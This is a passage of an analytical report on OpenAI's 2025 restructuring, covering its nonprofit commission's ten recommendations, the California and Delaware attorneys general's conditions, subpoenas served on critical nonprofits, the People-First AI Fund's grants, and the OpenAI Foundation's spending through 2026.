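The report is worded more firmly than its reputation as non-binding advice might suggest. In the ten recommendations, excluding quotations from participants, the commissioners used "should" eighteen times, "must" four times and "may" only once, in a remark about other philanthropies. "May" is more prominent in the framing. The recommendations are subtitled "What May Happen Now to Honor the Charter and the People", and the commissioners introduced their governance principles as things that oversight "may include".

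The report's vague nouns weaken it more than its cautious verbs do. Its request for term limits for grant-making staff is clear, since a staff handbook would show whether the nonprofit had adopted them. Its call for "relational governance" is unclear, even though the commissioners wrote that it "must" reflect the people the nonprofit claims to serve. OpenAI could accept that recommendation in full without knowing, or having to explain, what it had agreed to do.

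The vagueness matters most for how much power communities would have. The Associated Press reported that the commission wanted an organization "governed by everyday people". The commissioners did recommend that the nonprofit hire such people, including into leadership, and set up regional centres where local institutions would help design its funding priorities. They also wanted public feedback to have visible effects, and an explanation when it had none. But they did not ask for a community seat on either board, or for communities to have the right to choose a director or veto a decision. Even the emergency fund would be "governed by the nonprofit", with community partners helping to design it.

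At the Southern California listening session, people told the commission that OpenAI should support community groups to "meaningfully govern" how it distributed resources. Brandon Nicholson of the Hidden Genius Project warned against merely hoping that the company would listen and insisted on a place at the table, even though his organization partners with OpenAI. The commissioners printed both statements prominently, but their own recommendations asked for less. They would have given communities better ways to be heard while leaving OpenAI free to refuse their requests.

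The members may have had good reasons for stopping there. OpenAI had not asked them to redesign its boards, and a union leader and a Republican fundraiser might have agreed more easily on general principles than on who should hold a veto. An ambitious demand could also have led OpenAI to dismiss the whole report. But the company was still waiting for approval from two attorneys general, so it had more reason to listen in July 2025 than it would have after the restructuring closed. OpenAI would have found it awkward to publicly refuse a short, specific request for community-chosen directors.

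### OpenAI's reply and the proposed report card

In the board's brief published response, OpenAI thanked the members of what it called the "independent" commission, described community leaders' contributions as "valuable input" and promised to keep listening and learning. It did not accept or reject any of the ten recommendations, or set a date for a fuller answer. It quoted the original mandate on philanthropy but did not mention the commissioners' advice on valuation, conflicts of interest or the attorneys general.

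In its reply, the board committed to a nonprofit that would be "well-resourced, mission-led, and responsive" to the communities it served. Critics of the restructuring would have agreed with that goal. They disputed how much money the nonprofit would get, who would interpret its mission and what would happen if it failed to respond. OpenAI published the full report alongside its statement, so anyone could see what the board had left unanswered.

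The commissioners had planned for this to some extent. They wanted an independent author to produce a public report card a year later, covering OpenAI and its competitors, and suggested five things that it could assess:

1. Whether the nonprofit had adopted its mission and values charter and put it into practice.
2. Whether money had reached civic organizations and other work that gave people more power over their own lives.
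3. Whether communities had a role in governance "with consequence".
4. Whether the nonprofit had changed its philanthropic habits, by sharing influence, supporting innovation and valuing human leadership.
5. Whether other AI companies had shown similar integrity, particularly in dealing with the loss of jobs.

The third test is more demanding than the recommendation behind it, because a feedback form might satisfy the recommendation's call for a formal way of listening but would hardly count as governance with consequence. The fourth is looser than its recommendation because it drops the term limits, which an assessor could have checked. The fifth depends on companies that had never asked for the commission's opinion.

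The commissioners wrote that in a year "the world will look back" and that they would too, but they did not name anyone to write the report card or pay for it.

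## May to October 2025: what changed OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI changed its restructuring plan twice in 2025. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. In October it accepted conditions from California and Delaware that went further than the May promise. The commission delivered its report about ten weeks after the May announcement, so the report cannot have caused the first change but could have influenced the second.

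### What OpenAI said on 5 May

The new plan kept most of the December 2024 proposal. The one key difference, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), was that the nonprofit would retain control. OpenAI still intended to turn the business into a public benefit corporation and remove the cap on investors' returns.

OpenAI may therefore have given up less than the headlines implied. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter sent to Rob Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers said that many potential investors had stayed away because the old structure did not offer ordinary, easily understood shares. The new plan solved that problem while keeping a charity in control.

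Board chair Bret Taylor wrote that the board had made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the offices of the two attorneys general. Sam Altman gave almost the same explanation in a letter to employees. He mentioned the commission twice, both times in connection with future work. He looked forward to working out the details with the attorneys general, Microsoft and "our newly appointed nonprofit commissioners", and he expected the commission's recommendations on charitable work soon. OpenAI had named the members only 20 days earlier.

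Neither Taylor nor Altman identified the "civic leaders". In the letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers used the phrase again when describing how the board had reached its decision. They also called the charities petitioning against the restructuring "civic and nonprofit leaders", and said the commissioners would learn from civic leaders. The civic leaders were therefore probably people outside the commission, and may have included some of OpenAI's critics.

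### The two attorneys general

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans but before the company published them. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice says she aimed from the start to put the mission ahead of investors' returns, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure it got fair financial terms and access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta, California's attorney general, began investigating earlier. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (October 2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation that involved "extensive negotiations".

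The attorneys general come closest to passing the four-part test for constraint. By their account, they took their position before OpenAI decided, and OpenAI's December announcement shows that the company had wanted something else. OpenAI then moved towards what they asked for. They could also have gone to court to stop the transaction, and even a delay would have been expensive because OpenAI's investors had set a deadline.

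Both offices described their role after they had closed the deal, and neither has published what it told OpenAI before 5 May, which weakens their accounts. OpenAI's explanation, given on the day of the announcement, supports them. OpenAI had reason to be gracious to the officials whose approval it needed, but it would be odd for it to invent pressure that made its change of plan look less than voluntary.

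### The campaigns by charities and former employees

On 9 April, the Californian charities petitioned Bonta to halt the conversion. Later that month, Not For Private Gain, whose organizers include former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, sent an open letter to both attorneys general. SiliconANGLE reported that former employees had also petitioned both offices.

These groups had also taken a position before OpenAI decided, and OpenAI moved towards it. But they had no power over the transaction, so any influence they had probably came through the attorneys general. The Blue Cross case was similar, except that advocates there had to prompt the regulator to act. Both investigations of OpenAI were well under way before the April letters arrived.

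The campaigners could still have made it harder for the attorneys general to accept less. Former employees in particular could explain what the nonprofit's control had meant inside the company. In a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a group of them called the structure "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". In May, OpenAI's lawyers quoted that line to Bonta to defend the company's record, relying on its critics' argument for nonprofit control.

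### Musk's lawsuit and his takeover bid

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, had sued in 2024, accusing the company of betraying its charitable mission. He also applied to Bonta for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Bonta refused, so the state kept its power to enforce charity law instead of letting a competitor of OpenAI use it. OpenAI's lawyers reported the refusal to the court on 15 April in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

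According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 after less than two hours. The defence had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit business and sued too late. The suit may still have had an effect a year earlier, when OpenAI could not have known the outcome. Keeping the nonprofit in control gave the company a better answer to the charge that it was abandoning its charity, but there is no direct evidence that this is why the board changed course.

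Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI may have mattered more. Taylor testified that a consortium led by xAI formally offered to buy the nonprofit in February 2025, Hairsine reported for the German broadcaster DW. That month, according to a Financial Times article cited by Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers over the company's directors, possibly to fend off a takeover. Such powers could deter a buyer, who would gain little from acquiring shares without being able to replace the directors.

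This complicates the claim that the attorneys general forced OpenAI to act against its wishes. By February, OpenAI's managers had their own reason to let the nonprofit choose the directors, which was to keep Musk out. That doesn't mean they wanted the nonprofit to have any other power. A right to block the release of an unsafe model, for example, wouldn't help keep him out.

### Private advice from the commissioners

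The commissioners had been in their posts for almost three weeks when OpenAI changed its plan, so they had time to influence the change through a few telephone calls. Newsday reported that they had decided to avoid Altman, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The board made the decision to change the plan, and the commissioners could have spoken to Taylor or another director.

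However, the explanation fails the first part of the test, because nobody has produced evidence that the commissioners took a position on control before 5 May. Even in July, they did not explicitly ask for the nonprofit to stay in control. OpenAI had good reason to advertise their influence, since its lawyers were about to present them to Bonta as a point in its favour. But Taylor did not mention them, and Altman mentioned them only to say he would consult them next.

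### From a promise to enforceable conditions

Many campaigners were not satisfied with the May announcement. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May, listing its concerns about the new plan. Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged them in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject a later proposal to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

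The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions and did not block the restructuring. OpenAI and California signed their memorandum of understanding on 27 October, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day. Five of the terms most directly affect who oversees the business.

The nonprofit alone appoints the business's directors, and it can remove them. OpenAI had already promised this in May, so the agreements mainly made that promise enforceable by a state. The nonprofit keeps these powers as long as it holds a special class of stock, which only its own board can decide to give up. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but this is hard to do against the nonprofit's wishes. The nonprofit has a 26% stake, so if every share carries one vote, its opponents would need about nine-tenths of all the other shares.

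In October OpenAI agreed that the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. This was the biggest advance on the May plan. OpenAI's lawyers had said in their letter to Bonta that the directors would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The directors can still weigh shareholders' financial interests in other matters, including lobbying. Not For Private Gain regretted this because the company's commercial interests may conflict with its mission in those matters too.

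The change between those two documents is the best evidence in the restructuring that somebody constrained OpenAI, because its earlier position is in writing and takeover defence doesn't explain the change. OpenAI may not have fought hard on this point, since the lawyers were describing the ordinary rule in Delaware and had told Bonta that details remained to be settled. But the company had not volunteered the stricter rule, and Jennings says she had sought it from the beginning.

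The business needs the Safety and Security Committee's approval for its actions on safety and security. This was less of a gain, because the parties agreed that the committee's right would be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The attorneys general preserved a power that OpenAI might otherwise have let lapse when it created a separate company. OpenAI must give California the contract that sets out the right, and warn the state before making material changes to the committee's authority. The public has no access to the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI could settle doubts about the scope of the right by publishing the contract's wording.

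OpenAI also had a year to ensure that a second director, besides the safety committee's chair, served only on the nonprofit's board. It met this condition about six weeks before the deadline by appointing Paul Christiano, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Directors who sit on both boards must attend annual training on their different duties, taught by outside lawyers and the business's chief compliance officer. The compliance officer is a questionable choice because the training covers when directors must put the charity ahead of the business.

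Finally, the business must publish a report at least once a year to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". Delaware does not require this of public benefit corporations in general. But the California Attorney General did not specify what the report must contain or require an independent check, and the requirement is worded as if there will be progress to demonstrate. The private meetings may be more informative, since the state can question senior managers every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.

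The nonprofit gained a great deal compared with the December 2024 plan, but it lost powers it had held under the structure OpenAI had used since 2019. These were direct control over the management of the business, its claim to all profits above the investors' cap, and the exclusive right to govern artificial general intelligence if OpenAI built it. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the company's first proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission. Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, called it a "hastily arranged deal" that could not "sanitize" unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

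### How the terms compare with the commission's advice

Three months before the agreements, the commission published its principles for governing the nonprofit. Several of those principles resemble the terms OpenAI accepted.

| Subject | What the commission wanted | What OpenAI agreed to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the mission | Nonprofit directors put the public mission first | The same, and the business's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Stronger |
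| Attorneys general | Their oversight continues after the review | Advance notice of major changes, regular meetings and a court to settle disputes | Stronger |
| Conflicts of interest | Robust rules, with higher standards for the nonprofit | Conflict policies, annual training and a second nonprofit-only director | Stronger on who sits on the boards |
| Public reports | Regular reports with evidence of success | Annual reports on progress towards the mission | Similar, but with no standard of evidence |
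| Funding | Enough money to run programmes permanently | Free access to the business's staff and technology, and fair terms for the nonprofit's stake | Partial match, with no guaranteed cash |
| Community feedback | The public can see how feedback changes the nonprofit's behaviour | No equivalent term | Missing |
| Safety approval | No equivalent recommendation | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release | Only in the agreements |

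The agreements are strongest on matters in which the attorneys general had their own legal interest: charitable assets, directors' duties and their ability to supervise both. They contain nothing on community feedback, the subject on which Huerta and colleagues gave their most distinctive advice. If the commission had shaped the agreements, they would probably include something on its main concern.

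Such resemblances would also arise without any influence from the commission. Charity lawyers routinely ask for loyal directors, rules on conflicts of interest and public reports, and Jennings had been working on control and fair treatment since before the commission existed. There is no sign that OpenAI resisted the commission's requests on these points and then gave way. The commissioners' endorsement of state oversight might have made it more awkward for OpenAI to complain about the terms.

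Neither California's memorandum nor the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement mentions the commission. In October, OpenAI credited the commissioners for its charitable plans but not for the new controls on the business.

### The subpoenas

While OpenAI was negotiating with the attorneys general, it also demanded documents from nonprofits that had criticized it. Its lawyers had been linking critics to Musk since the spring. In the letter of 15 May, they told Bonta that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". After naming Musk as the leading detractor, they wrote that OpenAI had increased its contact with nonprofits and created the commission "especially in the face of such detractors".

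In early August, OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in connection with Musk's lawsuit, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes a news report that OpenAI sought documents on whether Musk had helped to found Encode, and any messages between the group, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Calvin said there were none.

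OpenAI also wanted Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill that required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode was campaigning for the bill, and OpenAI had asked the governor's office to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements. Calvin waited until the bill became law to publicly accuse OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*).

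Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, received similar demands at his home in Oklahoma. He said he would happily have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that the company in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas by mid-October, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* identified several more of them, including the San Francisco Foundation and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. These groups were central to the campaigns for nonprofit control. The foundation had helped lead the charities' petition, and three of the four people who signed Not For Private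 Gain's November statement worked for Legal Advocates or Encode.

In the same year that OpenAI's commissioners asked the San Francisco Foundation how AI could help people, OpenAI's lawyers demanded its documents.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of a lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said Encode's funding was not fully disclosed, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with a competitor. He told critics that delivery by a sheriff's deputy was standard and that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin. He also denied that the company had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on aligning the bill with other standards, according to The Decoder.

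This defence is partly reasonable, because a company fighting a rival in court has reason to ask who paid for a brief supporting the rival. But OpenAI did not need Calvin's messages about a state bill, or the names of people who had talked to Johnston about the restructuring, to find out whether Musk had given them money. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that criticizing the company might put his career at risk, and warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Encode refused to provide any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not replied.

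Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI meant to frighten its critics or was careless about how much it demanded. If it wanted to silence them, it failed with the most prominent ones, since Calvin and his colleagues published a detailed assessment of the restructuring in November. Groups with less legal help may have reacted differently. In 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which was by then one of the richest charities in the world and a possible source of grants for many of them.

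## July 2025 to December 2026: what became of the commission's recommendations

The day after OpenAI published the commission's report, it acted on one of the ten recommendations by launching a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, which *A $50 million fund to build with communities* described as "answering the call from the Commission". By the end of 2026, the company and its charity had committed $100 million in this way, but they had done much less about the recommendations that would have given outsiders a share in running the charity.

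### How an emergency fund became an AI fund

The commissioners had wanted an emergency fund for community organizations that had lost other donors, and they did not ask that recipients take an interest in AI. They warned that the fund was "not a substitute for the structural transformation" they sought elsewhere in the report.

OpenAI kept the commission's sense of urgency but changed what the money was for. In July 2025 it said it would help groups use AI in education, health care, economic opportunity and community organizing. In September it published the rules for what it now called the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025) listed three areas: helping people understand AI, letting communities guide how they use it, and widening access to good work. Community organizing was no longer listed, although it was among the first things the commissioners wanted the nonprofit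 to fund.

Applicants had to be US public charities with annual budgets under $10 million. OpenAI preferred those with budgets above $500,000, which worked against the smallest volunteer groups. OpenAI also ruled out organizations that would pass the money on to others, and centres housed inside larger institutions. Applicants did not need experience with AI. The grants were unrestricted, so winners could spend the money on rent or salaries. This followed the commissioners' advice to trust grantees from the start. The application form had only four short questions, which suited the commissioners' dislike of slow and elaborate grant-making.

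Nearly 3,000 organizations applied between 8 September and 8 October 2025. In December OpenAI awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them, about 7% of applicants, and promised to pay by the end of the year. The average grant was about $195,000. Many of the winners had never used AI or were only beginning to explore it. According to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*, few winners were technology groups, and the list included dance companies and local newsrooms. Organizers still received money despite the change in wording. The recipients included PICO California, a network of faith-based community organizers, and a training foundation for construction labourers.

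The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, or 10% of its annual budget. It mentioned in its application that it already used ChatGPT, and it proposed to look into developing two apps, one to match a conductor's comments to the relevant moments in a recorded rehearsal. The grant fits Dolores Huerta's advice to support community music. But the commissioners had also complained that charities adopt a funder's language to win its money, and that is hard to avoid when an AI company asks an orchestra about AI.

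The fund met the commissioners' request for flexible money better than their request for emergency help. Five months from report to award is fairly quick for a new grant-maker but slow for a charity about to close, and an extra 10% would not replace a major donor's money for long.

### Who chose the grantees

The commission's mandate had ended with its report, but some members continued to work on the fund. Daniel Zingale, the convener, helped turn the recommendations into a grant programme. According to OpenAI, his team reviewed the applications with outside grant-making experts, advisers and members of the commission. People read every application, and the OpenAI Foundation's board made the final decisions, so the commissioners who took part could influence who got money but could not award any themselves.

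The Dolores Huerta Foundation was one of the 208 winners. So were Radio Bilingüe, Hispanas Organized for Political Equality, PICO California and an association of African American school superintendents, all of which the commissioners had quoted in their report. This does not prove favouritism, since the commissioners had sought out respected community groups and a fund for such groups would naturally attract the same ones. But OpenAI did not say which commissioners besides Zingale had reviewed applications, or whether Huerta had stood aside from the decision on her own foundation. It listed the states where each winner worked but not the size of its grant. The commission had asked for strong rules on conflicts of interest and a public dashboard of grants, and either would have made these choices easier to defend.

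About a third of the winners worked only in California, which has roughly 12% of the US population. OpenAI attributed the state's large share to a long-standing commitment to its home. The timing also suited OpenAI. Applications closed 19 days before Attorney General Rob Bonta signed his agreement with the company, so many Californian charities were hoping for a grant while he was still deciding. There is no evidence that this affected his decision, and some of the state's best-known nonprofits continued to oppose the restructuring.

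The Foundation's board chose the recipients of the remaining $9.5 million more directly. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) named six:

- **CareMessage**, which sends health advice to low-income patients by text message
- **Dollar For**, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven
- **Every Cure**, which looks for new uses for existing drugs
- **The Manton Center** at Boston Children's Hospital, which studies rare diseases
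- **OCHIN**, which helps community clinics use digital tools
- **The Lenfest Institute for Journalism**, which will train local reporters to use AI

These grants averaged about $1.6 million, eight times as much as those in the open competition. They went to organizations with bigger technical ambitions, including the Manton Center, which is the kind of centre within a larger institution that OpenAI had excluded in September. The contrast may mean that the commissioners and other outside reviewers steered the open competition towards smaller community groups. But OpenAI had set aside the second group of grants for advanced AI work in fields such as health, so the recipients would have been different whoever chose them.

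### Whether the commission caused the spending

The commissioners asked for a fund before OpenAI announced one, and the one it announced was close to what they had asked for. It is less clear what OpenAI would have done without them. OpenAI had said in April that it was seeking "to expand its philanthropic efforts", so it already intended to give more money away. It also could not have designed a $50 million programme overnight, so either the commissioners had told the company in advance what they would recommend, or it was already preparing something similar.

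OpenAI has given different accounts of where the idea for the fund came from. In September 2025 it credited the commission's listening sessions, conversations with the American Federation of Teachers and a technology programme for older adults, and a "Nonprofit Jam" that brought together 1,000 charity leaders in ten locations. By June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said only, in *Committing to communities* (2026), that it had launched the fund "at the recommendation of our Nonprofit Commission". The Foundation offered no new evidence for giving the commission more of the credit.

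The form of the grants is better evidence of the commission's influence than the total. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had emphasized AI tools that would cut charities' overheads, but the fund gave charities cash that they could spend on overheads. The commission probably contributed to that change, especially since Zingale went on to set up the programme. Its effect on the total is much less certain. OpenAI might have given the $50 million anyway, because it was trying to satisfy two attorneys general and answer a coalition of angry charities, and a popular grant programme would have helped with both.

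The fund's renewal in 2026 is harder to explain as a bid for approval, because both states had finished reviewing the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation committed another $50 million and accepted applications from 15 June to 15 July. It gave priority to groups that help people with legal problems, public benefits and disability services, and also sought arts organizations and local media. The Grant Brief (2026), a newsletter about funding opportunities, reported that a grant could equal up to 10% of a group's annual budget. By autumn the Foundation had announced the new grantees.

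The commissioners had recommended working through community foundations and other intermediaries that local people already trusted. OpenAI at first refused to fund any organization that planned to pass its grant on. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation changed the competition's rules to admit some of these organizations because they could reach grassroots groups that struggle to get money from big donors. This reversal is better evidence of the commission's influence than immediate agreement would have been.

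The commission may not have caused even this change. The Foundation attributed its new rules to lessons from the first year and feedback from communities. OpenAI had received a number of questions about eligibility within two days of publishing the original rules, so pressure from frustrated applicants might have been enough to change them.

The Foundation also told applicants in 2026 that they did not have to use any particular AI product and that their choice would not affect its decisions. This partly answers the worry that OpenAI's charity would find customers for its business, though a group that receives money from OpenAI to explore AI may still try ChatGPT first.

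### A billion dollars from a very rich charity

The fund is a small part of the Foundation's plans. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing AI's risks, but set no timetable. In March 2026 it announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and communities. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years, even if all of the spending counted towards that commitment.

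How generous $1 billion is depends on what the Foundation could afford. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and by September 2026 Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year, which is a useful comparison even though the OpenAI Foundation is not bound by that rule.

| | Stake of $130 billion (October 2025) | Stake of $200 billion (September 2026) |
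|---|---|---|
| The first $50 million fund | 0.04% of the stake | 0.025% of the stake |
| The $1 billion plan | 0.8% of the stake | 0.5% of the stake |
| What a 5% payout would be | $6.5 billion a year | $10 billion a year |

The Foundation has some excuse for spending less than 5%. Almost all of its wealth is in shares of a company not yet listed on a stock exchange, so it cannot sell them as easily as an ordinary foundation sells its investments. It is also new, and a charity with few staff would probably waste a lot of money if it tried to give away $10 billion in its first year.

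Protecting its control of OpenAI is a weaker reason for keeping the shares, because its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on them. The shares do help it block a vote to dismiss directors, but selling a twentieth of them would reduce its stake only from 26% to 24.7%. Its opponents would then need about 89% of all the other votes instead of 90%.

Not For Private Gain found the slow pace especially surprising because Sam Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call artificial general intelligence. If he was right, a charity meant to help humanity prepare for such systems had little time left.

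Staffing partly explains the delay. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Wojciech Zaremba, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, leads its work on AI resilience. Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of health and scientific research, leads the life sciences programme. Not For Private Gain welcomed both appointments but noted in September that the Foundation still had no chief executive. It had published a recruitment appeal the month before.

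The OpenAI Foundation's March plan included jobs and the economy, but by late September its three listed priority programmes were life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. The commissioners had made closing economic gaps their first long-term priority. The Foundation had not abandoned work on jobs, and in June it had become a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain questioned why the charity was involved, since Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, workers gained nothing extra from the Foundation's money.

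The civil society programme aims to help "communities worldwide benefit from AI now and at scale". In September the Foundation publicized projects on forecasts for small farmers and on voice technology. These projects may do a lot of good, possibly more per dollar than grants to American community groups. But the commissioners wanted their "people sector" to influence AI companies, and a farmer can benefit from a better forecast without gaining influence over the company behind it.

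### The ten recommendations at the end of 2026

OpenAI has never published a point-by-point response to the recommendations. The company or the Foundation may have acted privately on those marked "no public evidence" in the table.

| Recommendation | What has happened | Source | Already planned, or required by others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A people-first charter | No public evidence of a new charter; OpenAI still publishes its older one | Not For Private Gain | The restructuring agreements require the older charter |
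| 2. Investment and ownership | The Foundation received a 26% stake; no public evidence that it invests in community-owned projects | OpenAI; Delaware Department of Justice | The attorneys general sought fair terms for the stake |
| 3. Independence and legal accountability | A second nonprofit-only director, and continued state oversight | *OpenAI Report Card*; California Attorney General | Both required by the attorneys general |
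| 4. Systems of everyday life | Grants for community services and health, and support for RAISE US | OpenAI Foundation; Not For Private Gain | OpenAI already planned to give more, including in health |
| 5. An emergency fund | Two $50 million commitments, both tied to an interest in AI | OpenAI; OpenAI Foundation | More giving was planned; no public evidence that this fund was |
| 6. Democratic fluency | Grants for AI literacy in 2025, and for local media and libraries in 2026 | OpenAI; OpenAI Foundation | No public evidence |
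| 7. A new kind of philanthropy | Unrestricted grants and a short application; no public evidence of term limits, long-term grants or a rule on human leaders | OpenAI | No public evidence |
| 8. A mixed operating model | Open competitions and larger grants chosen by the board; no public evidence of regional centres | OpenAI Foundation | No public evidence |
| 9. Rapid response | No public evidence of a reserve or dedicated staff | None | No public evidence |
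| 10. Community accountability | Some feedback reflected in the 2026 rules; no public evidence of a way to dissent | OpenAI Foundation | No public evidence |

The clearest changes to who governs the charity came from the attorneys general. Where the commission was the more likely influence, OpenAI mostly made grants.

### The recommendations to share power

The commissioners wanted communities to see how their comments had changed a decision, or learn why they had not. The 2026 grant rules come closest to this. The OpenAI Foundation said it had revised its focus areas and eligibility criteria partly in response to communities, but it did not say who had asked for what, or which requests it had refused. A charity that had asked for larger grants, or for a fund unconnected to AI, would not know whether anyone had considered the idea, though one that had complained about the ban on regranting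 could guess that it had been heard.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit had also suggested that the nonprofit give an annual account of its mistakes as well as its successes. The Foundation has published its application criteria and the names of its grantees, which many private donors do not do, but there is no public evidence that it has produced the annual account. The annual report that the restructuring agreements require would not be a substitute, because it covers the business and need not explain how anyone handled public comments.

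The commissioners asked for dissent procedures to be "built into" the nonprofit's design but didn't describe any. A simple procedure might let grantees send objections to a director outside the grant-making staff and require the board to publish a reply. There is no public evidence that this or any other procedure exists. OpenAI soon subpoenaed its critics, which showed why dissenters needed some protection. A confidential or independent channel would make it safer for groups seeking grants to object.

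The commissioners said the nonprofit's staff and leadership should include organizers, community technologists and public-interest practitioners, and called this "a condition of legitimacy". The two programme heads the Foundation has named are well qualified, but one is a founder of OpenAI and the other is a science funder. The three directors who joined its board in 2026 are two bank executives and an AI safety researcher. Zingale, who has worked in state government and at a health foundation, comes closest to the commissioners' description, but he helped to run a fund and did not join the board. The Foundation may also have organizers among its more junior staff whom it has not publicly named.

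This record has two plausible readings. In the favourable one, five people with no votes helped steer $40.5 million in unrestricted cash to 208 groups, many of which a technology company would ordinarily have overlooked. The money paid for real services, and the Foundation renewed its commitment after it no longer needed approval for the restructuring.

On the critical reading, OpenAI adopted the inexpensive recommendations but not the ones that would have shared control. The first fund cost less than 0.05% of the Foundation's wealth, and the Foundation's board kept the final decision on every grant. Outsiders got no right to choose a director, overturn a decision or make the board explain itself. The commission's vague wording made it easier for OpenAI to be selective.

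The critical reading explains more of the pattern, but cost and control cannot explain all of it. A written promise that the nonprofit's executives would remain human would have cost nothing and left the board's power intact, yet there is no public evidence that the Foundation made one. Term limits for grant-making staff would also have cost little. The Foundation may have given little attention to the details of the report after it set up the fund. It also had no full-time employees for the first eight months after the commission reported, which helps explain slow progress on staffing rules but does little to explain why it never answered the recommendations.

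### The commissioners after the report

The commissioners wrote in July 2025 that they would look back in a year. There is no public evidence that they have done so together, or that any of them has published an assessment of how OpenAI treated the ten recommendations. Their clearest later contribution is the work by Zingale and other members on the grants.

That work gave them some influence after their mandate ended, but it also made them less suitable as independent judges. A commissioner who helped select the grantees would be assessing her own decisions if she reviewed the fund. Huerta would also have a conflict of interest because her foundation received some of the money.

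No public evidence shows that anyone has produced the independent report card the commission proposed. In October 2026, critics of OpenAI published the *OpenAI Report Card*, but they graded the company on its legal duties and its agreement with California rather than on the tests the commission had suggested. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control without fulfilling the intent behind them. The Foundation could pay for the assessment the commission proposed with a tiny fraction of its grant budget, but someone else would have to choose the author to keep it independent.

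## October 2025 to 2026: the well-being council and ChatGPT's adult content

OpenAI asked its nonprofit commission about grants. A few months later it introduced another group of outsiders, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, to advise on its products. In January 2026 the council unanimously objected to a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had told them it was going ahead anyway, but in March it put the plan on hold indefinitely.

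### A council for the product

OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, that the council would help define and measure well-being, set priorities and design safeguards. It would also advise on "product, research, and policy decisions". Its mandate was much broader than the commission's and plainly covered what ChatGPT should be allowed to discuss.

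OpenAI named the members on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Most were academics who study how technology affects mental health. Mathilde Cerioli came from everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI's effects on children. Robert Ross, who had served on the nonprofit commission, also joined. He began his career as a paediatrician, so his expertise was more relevant to teenagers' use of a chatbot than to the governance of an AI company.

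The council had no suicide prevention expert, as *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported. The omission was surprising because families were accusing ChatGPT of contributing to teenagers' suicides. OpenAI's access to psychiatrists in a separate network of more than 250 physicians partly made up for the gap.

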